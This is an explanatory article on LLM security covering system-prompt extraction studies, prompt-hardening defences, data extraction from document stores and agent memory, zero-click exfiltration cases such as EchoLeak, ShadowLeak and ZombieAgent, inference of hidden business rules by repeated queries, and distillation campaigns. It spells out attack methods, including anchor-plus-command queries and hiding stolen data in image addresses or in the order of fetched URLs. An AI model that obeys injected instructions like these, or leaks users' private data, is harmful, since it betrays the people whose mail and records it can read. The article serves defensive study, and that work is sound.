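The score also has a more basic problem. Suppose someone asks the retailer's assistant twice to reflect on its guidelines and questions it once while posing as an auditor. Each time, the assistant says it helps with orders, accepts returns within 30 days and never offers discounts. The two reflective answers have a similarity of 0.94, and the answer to the auditor matches them at 0.88. The consistency score is 0.91, which counts as a clear success.

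The real system prompt tells the assistant to offer 15% off to customers who threaten to cancel, and it contains nothing about 30 days. The model made up that detail based on what shops usually do, and repeated it because the same model wrote all three answers. A model with no system prompt could score just as well by describing itself three times as helpful, honest and careful.

In a worked example from Zheng and colleagues, two answers each describe an assistant made by "Company Y" that is helpful, safe and honest and refuses harmful requests. The answers have a similarity of 0.891, which the researchers count as a high-confidence extraction, although nearly any assistant could have given either answer. When they graded the real results, 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, 29% had specific rules, and 2% (one model, xAI's Grok) reproduced actual prompt text.

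Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek under three techniques, OpenAI under one and StepFun under one, yet the extraction still counted as a success, with a consistency score of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on other developers' models. That seems likely, but it means at least part of what JustAsk "extracted" came from the models' training rather than from hidden text.

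It is therefore unclear whether there was a hidden prompt to recover. Someone who calls a model through a bare API normally writes the system prompt themselves or leaves it out. The model's developer may add its own text, but Zheng and colleagues don't report checking whether this happened for each of the 41 models. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles and denied having a document to quote, but they still counted a later five-turn conversation as a successful extraction. The 11-turn run against GPT-5.2-codex ended with the model filling in a template framed as a fictional example. Both models may have been describing how they were trained to behave. That would also explain why 96% of the recovered prompts mention avoiding harm, which the paper presents as evidence about how companies write prompts.

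The evidence is better where the original text is available. Decompiling Claude Code's software package reveals its prompts, and JustAsk's version of the Explore subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the original. Its version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the text xAI has published. For two coding tools with public source code, the scores were 0.872 (Gemini CLI) and 0.671 (Codex CLI). So the method can recover the substance of a real prompt, though the Codex CLI score would not meet the paper's own 0.7 threshold.

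Zheng and colleagues also report, separately from the Explore comparison, a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true text. This correlation comes from tests where every model had a known prompt, so it can't show how the consistency score behaves when a model has no prompt. A safer reading of the headline is that all 41 models gave consistent descriptions of themselves, and that a few of those descriptions were shown to match hidden text.

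### What a stolen prompt is worth to an attacker

Similarity scores can mislead even when the true prompt is known. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do these things scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, while a faithful paraphrase scores 27. They therefore added a structural keyword score, which measures the share of the prompt's distinctive terms (tool names, domain concepts, constraints) that appear in the extracted version.

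Their own attack, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of what agents' prompts usually contain. It works through the sections one at a time, compares each answer with the template and aims the next question at the gaps. They tested it on six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. Such agents show their users only clicks and typing, so the researchers extracted the prompts through indirect injection. They put the question in visible text on a malicious web page, and the agent read the page and typed its answer there.

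ExtraHerO's versions scored 0.78 to 0.87 for similarity to the real prompts, but their keyword scores ranged from 77% for MobileAgent to 4% for SeeAct. An older attack reached a similarity of 0.74 on MobileAgent without recovering any keywords. Li and colleagues used a different embedding model from Zheng and colleagues, so their similarity scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a similarity above 0.7 doesn't guarantee that an attacker has learned anything specific.

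Li and colleagues also measured what they call adversarial utility, the extra success that a stolen prompt brings to a later attack:

$$\text{utility} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with prompt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}$$

The later attack, an injection that tried to make a GPT-4o chatbot print a set phrase, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.33% without the stolen prompt and 76.67% with it.

That comparison changes the injection's wording as well as adding the stolen prompt, though. The version without the stolen prompt orders the model to ignore its instructions, while the version with it uses much gentler wording, asking the model to print the phrase to confirm that it has received the text that follows. The gentler wording alone might account for much of the gain, since Output2prompt's reconstructions contained almost none of the right keywords and still raised the success rate to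 40.67%. Testing the gentler wording with unrelated text attached would have separated the two effects.

Their observation about BrowserUse, an agent that controls a web browser, is more persuasive. The standard follow-up attack did worse on it than on the other agents. But the leaked instructions described a function for opening tabs, so the researchers could ask for it by name and send the agent to a page of their choosing.

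### Hardening the prompt

Operators often respond by adding more text to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with known system prompts. One version of each prompt had no protection, another asked the model not to share its configuration, and an attack-aware version listed JustAsk's techniques and told the model to refuse when it recognised one. The scores measure how similar the extracted text was to the original, so lower is better for the operator.

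| Model | No protection | "Do not share" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple request reduced the average similarity score by 6.0%, and the attack-aware text reduced it by 18.4%. These figures don't measure the change in the number of prompts stolen. The test prompts also came from the earlier extractions, so they were full of things each model says about itself anyway. A model that described its values without revealing any of its prompt would still score well above zero.

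Li and colleagues' results suggest that the 6.0% understates how much a simple instruction can help. When they told a chatbot to ignore requests for its instructions, ExtraHerO's similarity score fell only from 81 to 73, but its keyword score fell from 50% to 15%. The chatbot still described its job in general terms but revealed far fewer specifics. But they hadn't designed any of their attacks to get around a defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

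Two other teams have tried to find better wording. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, used a model to write a short "shield", a block of text that goes after the system prompt. The model proposed five candidates at a time, saw how each performed against 50 attacks, and wrote five more, for up to ten rounds. The search minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp(\beta R_a)$$

where $R_a$ is the share of the prompt's words that reappear in order in the reply to attack *a*, and β is 10. This formula gives most weight to the attack that recovers the most. A penalty ruled out shields that made the assistant noticeably worse at its ordinary work.

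They then tried attacks the search hadn't used on three small OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1-mini and prompts written to resemble real applications, one collection of 59 attacks extracted an unprotected prompt 59% of the time on average. A plain "do not reveal" instruction reduced this only to 51%, a decoy prompt to 41%, and the optimised shield to 5%. The plain instruction worked better on GPT-4o-mini, cutting the rate from 27% to 11%, so its value depends a good deal on the model.

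Jawad and Brunel also tested an output filter, a separate program that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter cut the leak rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 3%. When the attacks asked for the answer in another language, the leak rate with the filter was 48%, because a translation shares no five-word run with the original. With the shield, it was 6%.

An average of 5% can still leave a prompt exposed, because an attacker can try all 59 attacks and needs only one to work. The search aimed at the worst case, but the reported averages don't show how many prompts would withstand all 59. Jawad and Brunel also left out attacks that build up over several turns, the kind JustAsk used against the models that resisted it most.

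Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt before deployment. The new versions banned partial and reconstructable disclosures and put secrecy ahead of any formatting request from the user. Leaks through YAML fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89% to 54% on Llama-3-8B. On the Llama model, leaks through leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) rose slightly. The team measured only leaks, not whether the rewritten prompts still worked as intended. Small changes in the attacker's wording also affected leaks. Asking for a configuration file's comment format consistently produced more leaks than asking for the file format itself.

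Hardening takes little effort and seems worth doing, since it stops many casual attempts. But the tests of new wording ran fixed lists of attacks against small or older models. They don't account for the advantage of an attacker who can see a refusal and rephrase.

### Is a leaked prompt a vulnerability?

Security researchers disagree about how much leaked system prompts matter. Jawad and Brunel call the system prompt the "secret sauce" that separates a commercial product from the general model it runs on, and they note that people now buy and sell good prompts in online marketplaces. On this view, a leak is itself a loss, whether or not the law treats it as theft.

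OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* takes nearly the opposite position. It advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt exposes a database password or helps someone get around a spending limit, the mistake was putting the password in the prompt or relying on the prompt to enforce the limit.

Zheng and colleagues agree that operators should treat prompts as effectively public, but they also describe extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks. If a prompt explains when the model may make exceptions, an attacker who extracts it learns which exception to fake. This doesn't really conflict with OWASP's position, since a fact can be useful to an attacker even if nobody should have relied on keeping it secret.

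OWASP's 2026 list reflects both points. It replaces System Prompt Leakage with Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers the rest of the hidden context. According to Invicti, the new entry treats exposure mainly as something that worsens other risks, because leaked rules help attackers target injections and leaked tool descriptions give them more functions to misuse. Its severity scale runs from informational to critical. SecureFlag, a security-training company, says exposure matters when the details "materially increase attacker capability". The 2025 advice now applies to all hidden context, which Invicti quotes OWASP as calling "discoverable".

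It seems right to grade a leak by what the text lets someone do. If the retailer's assistant reveals that it was told to be polite, no harm is done. A leaked working password for the order database is an emergency, and the retailer should replace any password it finds in the prompt without waiting for evidence of a leak. Leaking the $100 limit falls in between, because code can enforce the limit but can't stop someone who knows it from making false claims for $99.

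The discount rule doesn't fit the scale so well, because a leak costs the retailer money even though no security control has failed.

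## Extracting private data

The discount rule is the retailer's secret, and the retailer bears the loss if it leaks. The assistant also handles text about customers, and leaking that can harm people who have never used the chat. This text can end up in an answer from the document store, a memory of earlier conversations, accounts that a user has connected to an assistant, or the data a developer used to train the model. Different people have access to each source, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

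### Asking the model to be discreet

Suppose the retailer stops looking up orders one at a time and instead copies every customer's order records into the document store, next to the staff notes on past complaints. The search now runs over all of these records. To protect privacy, the retailer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only the current customer's orders.

The customer with the cracked lamp asks whether this happens often. The search returns several passages, including a staff note about a Mr Okafor of 14 Mill Lane, whose lamp also arrived broken and who can't take calls this week because he is in hospital. All of that is now in the context window for her conversation. The model will probably say that a few other customers have had the same problem, but it might add that one in Mill Lane is still waiting for a replacement. That would be an accidental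 disclosure rather than an attack, since her question was honest.

An attacker would be more methodical. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on extracting the memories of LLM agents, gives the usual form of the attacker's message as

$$\text{query} = \text{anchor} \oplus \text{command}$$

where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The anchor steers the search, so the word "diabetes" would tend to bring back diabetic patients' records. The command tells the model to repeat whatever the search returned. The attacker keeps the command and changes the anchor until few new records appear.

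The retailer's sentence about discretion has to hold against every one of these messages. If each message has a probability *p* of getting a record out, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at 1%, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of success.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how well such an instruction works. They connected four models to stores of 1,000 documents, sampled from either patients' questions to doctors or the energy company Enron's emails. The search returned ten documents per query, so 100 queries could have retrieved a whole store if no document came up twice. The researchers allowed about 300. They counted a document as extracted only if the reply reproduced it almost word for word.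 The table gives the share of the medical documents that attackers extracted, with and without an instruction to keep them secret. SECRET is the researchers' own attack.

| Model | Best of five other attacks, no instruction | Best of five, with instruction | SECRET, no instruction | SECRET, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.3% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
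| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

The instruction worked well against the other attacks but had almost no effect on SECRET, which adapts its command to the target. SECRET uses one model to propose wordings and another to score the target's replies, repeating the process until a wording works. Against Gemini, this took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average. Attackers may not need to repeat the search for each target, because a wording found on Gemini also worked on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek with the instruction in place.

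These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Also, according to the paper's text, Claude refused the earlier attacks nearly every time even without the instruction, but the refusal rates in the table are between 0% and 45%. Neither point changes the comparison between the last two columns, which is the one that matters to the retailer.

### Checking permission before the search

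In the second version, the retailer deletes the sentence about discretion and changes the code that runs the search:

```
owner   = customer ID from the login session
allowed = public documents, plus records and notes
          where customer_id = owner
matches = the four passages in allowed closest to the message
```

The note about Mr Okafor is tagged with his customer ID, so the search excludes it when anyone else is logged in. The customer can't get the note by claiming to be a manager, asking for the answer in Morse code or hiding her request in a bedtime story.

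The reason is that the model calculates its reply from its trained parameters and the context window, and from nothing else. Call the customer's message *m* and the store *D*, and let *C*(*m*, *D*) be the context window that the code builds from them. Let *D′* be the same store with Mr Okafor's note deleted. The code skips his note either way, so the two windows are identical, and for every possible reply *r*

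$$P(r \mid C(m, D)) = P(r \mid C(m, D'))$$

The probability of each reply from the assistant is the same whether or not the note exists, so the reply can't reveal anything about the note. This is true for every message *m*, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A parameterised query gives the same kind of guarantee. The model could still guess that somebody in Mill Lane once bought a lamp, but the guess would be no better than if the retailer had no record of him.

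The argument only covers data that has no other way into the context window, and it is easy to leave one open. The customer ID has to come from the login, not from anything typed in the chat. The code also has to check who owns each record before it ranks the matches. If it takes the four best matches from the whole store and then discards those that belong to other people, a customer who gets only one passage back can infer that other people's records matched her question.

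Some documents have no obvious owner, such as a weekly summary of complaints that mentions nine customers by name. The retailer should keep these out of the customer assistant's search until someone has removed the names. Removing them is tedious, and a real system would probably go wrong at this step.

### Stores that every user may search

A permission check can't help when every user is allowed to search the whole store. A health-advice service might want its assistant to draw on thousands of past patients' questions without revealing any of them. Protecting those questions then depends on how the search and the model behave, so the measured extraction rates matter.

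Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six published attacks on stores of scientific, medical, financial and corporate text, using fourteen models in all and 200 queries per attack. They found that leakage depends on two things that vary separately. The anchors have to make the search return passages the attacker hasn't seen, and the command has to make the model repeat them. Multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the total:

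$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{trigger rate}$$

With GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, an attack that picks its anchors from keywords in earlier answers had 85.7% coverage and got the model to repeat text 99.0% of the time. Multiplying these two rates gives 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%. An attack that continues passages it has already extracted had 57.6% coverage, but it got the model to repeat text only 4.0% of the time and leaked 3.3%.

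The attacks ranked differently from model to model. The keyword attack got 88.3% on Gemini 3 Flash but 6.8% on DeepSeek-V3, where the continuation attack got 64.4%. An operator who tests one attack and sees a low number therefore learns very little, because a real attacker can try the others.

These percentages are shares of the maximum number of passages that 200 queries could return, not of the whole store. If a search returns four passages per query, the maximum is 800. A score of 80% would then mean 640 passages, which is under 1% of a 100,000-passage store. Leaking them would be a serious loss if each described a patient, but a small one if they were product manuals.

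Zhang and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, as do systems with extra components that keep answers closer to the retrieved text. Operators want both qualities, but a model that can accurately quote a returns policy can also accurately quote a patient's letter.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest extraction rates. Its program takes a passage it has already extracted and swaps tokens until the passage's embedding is far enough from everything seen so far, then sends the altered passage as the next anchor. The attack takes little compute because it needs no second language model. Within a fixed number of queries, it recovered up to 96.9% of a store, and it recovered half with as few as about a seventh of the queries that earlier attacks needed. Against systems that screened both incoming messages and outgoing replies,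 it extracted between 50.7% and 96.3%.

Screening works poorly against an attacker who asks ordinary questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under four defences. In one defence, a model rejected any message that seemed intended to extract documents. This blocked most of the attacks but missed one called IKEA, which contains no command. IKEA asks natural-sounding questions about one topic after another and collects the answers. Because the answers are paraphrases, IKEA scores lower on measures of word-for-word copying, but the answers can still reveal private facts such as a diagnosis.

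A relevance threshold was more effective. Ordinary search returns the closest passages even if none is very close, while a threshold excludes passages that aren't similar enough to the query. With the threshold set at a cosine similarity of 0.3, attacks with random or artificial anchors retrieved much less, but IKEA's questions scored around 0.4 and mostly got through. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but the search also began to miss passages that honest users needed.

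Qi and colleagues found that data stores holding short statements of fact, each linking a person or thing to some attribute, leaked more private information per word than stores of whole emails or letters. An operator who condenses records to improve search may therefore help an attacker get more private information from the same amount of text.

An attacker can also use membership inference to try to find out whether the store contains a document they already have. He et al. point out that the attacker's prior knowledge limits what this can reveal. But if the store belongs to an addiction clinic, the attacker may only want to know whether a colleague's letter is in it.

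### Conversation memory

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to the context window in later ones. The retailer's assistant might record that a customer prefers evening deliveries because she works nights. Agents often keep these notes in the same kind of searchable store as documents, so an attacker can also use anchors and commands to extract them. According to *Isolated but Exposed*, in all existing attacks of this type, a malicious user sends queries to the system.

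If the code keeps a separate memory for each account, a user can search only their own notes. The same equation applies here as in the permission check. The remaining danger is that an attacker gets text into the victim's own conversation, where the victim's memory is legitimately in the context window.

Such an attacker can also write to the memory. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that could store malicious instructions in the chatbot's memory, where they would remain in later conversations. At the retailer, a planted review might lead the assistant to save a false note about the customer who asked about the lamp, and the note would remain after the retailer found and deleted the review.

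The retailer could reduce this risk by letting the model fill in only a few fixed fields, such as a preferred delivery time, and having code reject anything else. Customers should also be able to read and delete the notes about them. The notes don't need to include that the customer works nights, which a burglar could use to work out when her house is empty.

### Theft through connected accounts

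Office assistants often have access to a user's mailbox, calendar and files. The user can reach this data through the assistant, and so in a sense can anyone who is able to send that user an email. The theft needs three things:

1. Text from an outsider enters the context window.
2. The model can read private data in the same conversation.
3. Something carries data back out to a place the outsider can see.

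Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He notes that researchers had demonstrated such thefts in a dozen products before EchoLeak, the best-known example.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Security, the company that found it. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search brought the email into the context window along with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the window and writing it into the address of an image. The employee's software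 automatically fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had placed filters at several points along this route, and the researchers bypassed each one. The employee didn't have to click anything or even know the email existed.

A permission check would have passed at every step. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists the access that the attack relied on, which was the employee's own right to read their mail and files. Copilot was the confused deputy, using that right on behalf of someone who didn't have it. The equation above still holds for records the employee can't open, so permissions limit how much an attacker can steal. But they don't protect the records the employee can open, which for a finance director may be most of what a thief would want.

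EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed its servers by May, and both published in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. EchoLeak also wasn't the first flaw of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In both attacks, an email made Copilot gather data from the inbox, but the earlier one sent the data out only if the user clicked a link. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its significance when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system.

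Two attacks disclosed in 2026 used different routes. In January, Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, as reported in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation, summarised the victim's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. With many companies' settings, the attacker could open that event. The victim, meanwhile, got a normal-looking answer. This was also a demonstration, and Google has fixed the flaw. The attack used no image or web address, so a defence that looked only for suspicious links would have missed it.

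In June, researchers at Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), another vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web reports that one click on a crafted link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. In January, Varonis researchers had published Reprompt, a similar one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Reprompt's link contained the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as the user's prompt. Labeling outside text as untrusted would do little against this, because the instructions arrive as user input.

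Two attacks on ChatGPT show how hard it can be to stop stolen data from getting out. The security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing the results. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it would have left no trace on the network of the victim's employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to web addresses.

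Radware then found ZombieAgent, which extracted data without changing any address. The attacker supplied a set of fixed addresses, one per character, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed this in December. Nobody has reported a campaign of actual thefts using ShadowLeak, and Radware presented ZombieAgent as research. Such leaks are hard to prevent because any choice the model makes can carry information if an outsider can observe it. Blocking one channel still helps, because it forces the attacker to find another. Amazon responded to a related flaw in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying any links.

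Removing either of the other two ingredients also makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that ignores outside email can't summarise a supplier's offer, and one with no access to private files is of little use for office work. Some designs keep all three but control which data may flow where.

There is evidence that attackers have started to try this. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and Forcepoint have found hidden instructions on the open web aimed at AI agents, and names data exfiltration and stolen credentials as the result. Such an instruction proves that somebody wanted to steal data, but confirming a theft would also require evidence that an agent read the page, obeyed the instruction and sent real data to the attacker.

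### Training data and invented details

The permission check works only if the model's parameters don't depend on Mr Okafor's note. If the retailer fine-tunes a model on past support conversations, the note can influence the parameters, which are the same whoever is logged in. The retailer can't look up which customer a parameter belongs to. It can protect him only by removing his details before training or by using an output filter set up to detect them afterwards. Keeping the records in a data store and checking permissions is much safer.

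The same applies to the developer's original training data, except that anyone who can query the model is a potential attacker. Models sometimes memorize training text well enough to reproduce it. He et al. accept that researchers have shown this, but call extracting the original training data exceptionally difficult.

They also ran SECRET against the four models with no document store attached, and extracted nothing. This control was sensible because the Enron emails have been public for years and a model might have memorised them. The result suggests that the documents in the main experiment came from the store. It doesn't show that the models had memorised no emails, because SECRET's command is to return retrieved text and there was none. A more natural test of memorisation would be to give a model the opening of an email and check whether it continued with the original wording.

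Private data can get into training sets by accident. An employee of the retailer might paste a list of complaints into a public chatbot to sort it, and the chatbot's developer might train on users' conversations. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second on its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine says that in the typical case, users enter such data by mistake and it later appears in the application's conversations. It adds that practitioners' worry about this risk closely matches the recorded incidents. This can happen without an attacker, so filters that look for attacks won't catch it.

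Models sometimes invent the private details they give. A model with no information about a person can still answer a question about where they live with a house number, street and town, because its training data contained many addresses. Repeating the question doesn't show whether the address is real, since a model can give the same invented answer each time, as it can with an invented system prompt.

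A better test is to ask about people who don't exist. If the model gives equally detailed addresses for them, the detail in Mr Okafor's address is no evidence of a leak. An exact match with a real record is stronger evidence, depending on how hard the record is to guess. A match on a common street name could be luck, but a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of matching a particular ten-digit phone number. Developers can also plant made-up numbers in the training data and test whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than similar numbers that weren't in the data.

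Invented answers are also a problem in studies of document stores. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if a judging model rates the answer as informative and the search returned at least one target document. They say this excludes hallucinated answers, but it doesn't fully do so, because the search may return one patient's letter while the model makes up a different patient. When the whole store is the target, any search that returns something meets the second condition. The benchmark also has measures that compare the answer with the retrieved text, and these are more reliable for detecting invented answers.

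The retailer has an advantage over these researchers if it logs its context windows. If a customer complains that the assistant gave out Mr Okafor's address, the retailer can check the log to see whether the address was in the window when the model wrote the reply. If it was, the search or a tool put it there, and the fix should be made in the code. The logs contain the same private data as the windows, so they need the same permission checks.

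## What competitors can learn, and what the law says about it

A rival shop wants to know how the retailer sets its prices, who supplies its goods and how its assistant handles an angry customer, and has little use for Mr Okafor's address. It can find out in four ways. It can extract the assistant's hidden instructions, which might take a single reply. It can collect the contents of the document store by asking about one product after another, and permission checks won't stop it, because the retailer wants every customer to have the manuals and product sheets. It can also infer business rules from the assistant's answers, or use those answers to train a copy of the assistant.

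Inference and copying don't require a leak. They rely on replies the retailer would willingly give a customer, so they are hard to filter out or sue over.

### Finding a discount threshold in ten questions

Suppose the retailer gives a bulk discount on its $40 lamps. The assistant quotes a total for any quantity, but its system prompt includes an instruction not to disclose where the discount starts. A rival knows only that the threshold is between 1 and 1,024 lamps.

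The rival first asks what 512 lamps would cost. The full price is $20,480, so a lower quote means that the discount starts at 512 or below, and a full-price quote means that it starts above 512. Either answer rules out half the range. The rival then asks about the middle of the half that remains, and so on. If the threshold is 300, the conversation goes like this:

| Question | Lamps | Discount? | The threshold must be between |
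|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 1 and 512 |
| 2 | 256 | No | 257 and 512 |
| 3 | 384 | Yes | 257 and 384 |
| 4 | 320 | Yes | 257 and 320 |
| 5 | 288 | No | 289 and 320 |
| 6 | 304 | Yes | 289 and 304 |
| 7 | 296 | No | 297 and 304 |
| 8 | 300 | Yes | 297 and 300 |
| 9 | 298 | No | 299 and 300 |
| 10 | 299 | No | 300 exactly |

Searching a range of $n$ possibilities takes $\log_2 n$ questions, rounded up. Ten are enough here because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and a range of a million would need 20. The rival also learns the size of the discount from the first answer. If 512 lamps cost $18,432, the discount is 10%.

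The search works only if larger orders never lose the discount and the assistant quotes correctly. A model that does its own arithmetic may make mistakes. If it wrongly discounted 256 lamps, the rival's eight remaining questions would all get full-price quotes, and the rival would conclude that the threshold was 256. Asking about 256 again from a new account would probably reveal the mistake.

The 15% discount takes longer to find because it depends on circumstances, not on a number. A rival can vary whether the customer complains, mentions a lower price elsewhere or threatens to cancel, which gives eight combinations to test. Since the model's replies vary, the rival might try each combination five times, or 40 conversations in all. Even then, it wouldn't learn that each customer can have the discount only once unless it threatened to cancel twice from the same account.

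A filter that checks messages one at a time can't prevent any of this. A question about the price of 288 lamps contains no injected instruction or request for secrets, and a hotel manager might ask it too.

An attack can be recognized by its sequence of quantities, each halfway between two earlier ones. A filter that examined whole conversations could look for this pattern, but the rival can ask each question from a different account. Honest buyers also try several quantities to see where the price drops. The retailer could have staff handle all large quotes, but then the assistant couldn't help the retailer's most valuable customers.

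### Copying behaviour through distillation

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The same process works on somebody else's model:

1. The rival picks an ability to copy and writes prompts that cover it. For the retailer's assistant, these might be 5,000 messages about returns, late deliveries and broken goods, with variations in the product and the customer's mood.
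2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It doesn't need the teacher's parameters or training data.
3. It discards duplicates and poor answers.
4. It trains the student, usually an existing model, to produce the saved replies.
5. It tests the student on new prompts, finds where it does worst, and writes more prompts of that kind.

In step 4, the training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

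$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's reply, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The sum is small when the student assigns a high probability to each token in the teacher's reply.

With enough examples, the student would start offering 15% to people who threaten to cancel, even if nobody at the rival shop had worked out the rule. It would also copy the teacher's mistakes and be unreliable on any subject the prompts didn't cover. It wouldn't have access to the retailer's order database.

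In one common variation, attackers try to obtain the teacher's step-by-step reasoning because it gives the student more to learn from than a bare answer. Google's Gemini normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In the other, the student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

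The retailer probably has less to fear from distillation than the developer of its model, because most of the assistant's ability comes from a model that the rival could also rent. An operator that has trained its own specialised model has more to lose. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis.

The possible saving for developers is very large. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a US law firm's collection of commentary, cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop and that R1, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, cost about $6 million in training compute. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the second leaves out research, staff and earlier experiments. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly from ChatGPT's answers.

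### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Within two weeks in February 2026, three American developers accused others of distilling their models. Google published its report on 12 February. The same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on China, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February. Everything in the table is the accusing company's own claim.

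| Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale | Claimed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nobody named | Over 100,000 prompts | Google's systems recognised the attack in real time |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure in the quoted passages | Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and code for collecting answers automatically |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata led to specific researchers |
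| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges, hundreds of accounts | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's product plans |

In the Google case, the prompts were meant to make Gemini show its full reasoning in the user's language. Google inferred from the range of tasks that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its defences protected the reasoning. It does not say how many accounts were involved. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and calls its claim of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

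Others have since overstated Google's claim. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood, a policy analyst, lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, but the Google report he cites attributes them to companies and researchers around the world.

OpenAI said in its memo that the accounts reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

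Anthropic gives the most detail, counting more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could generate legitimately. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and it says the labs used resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

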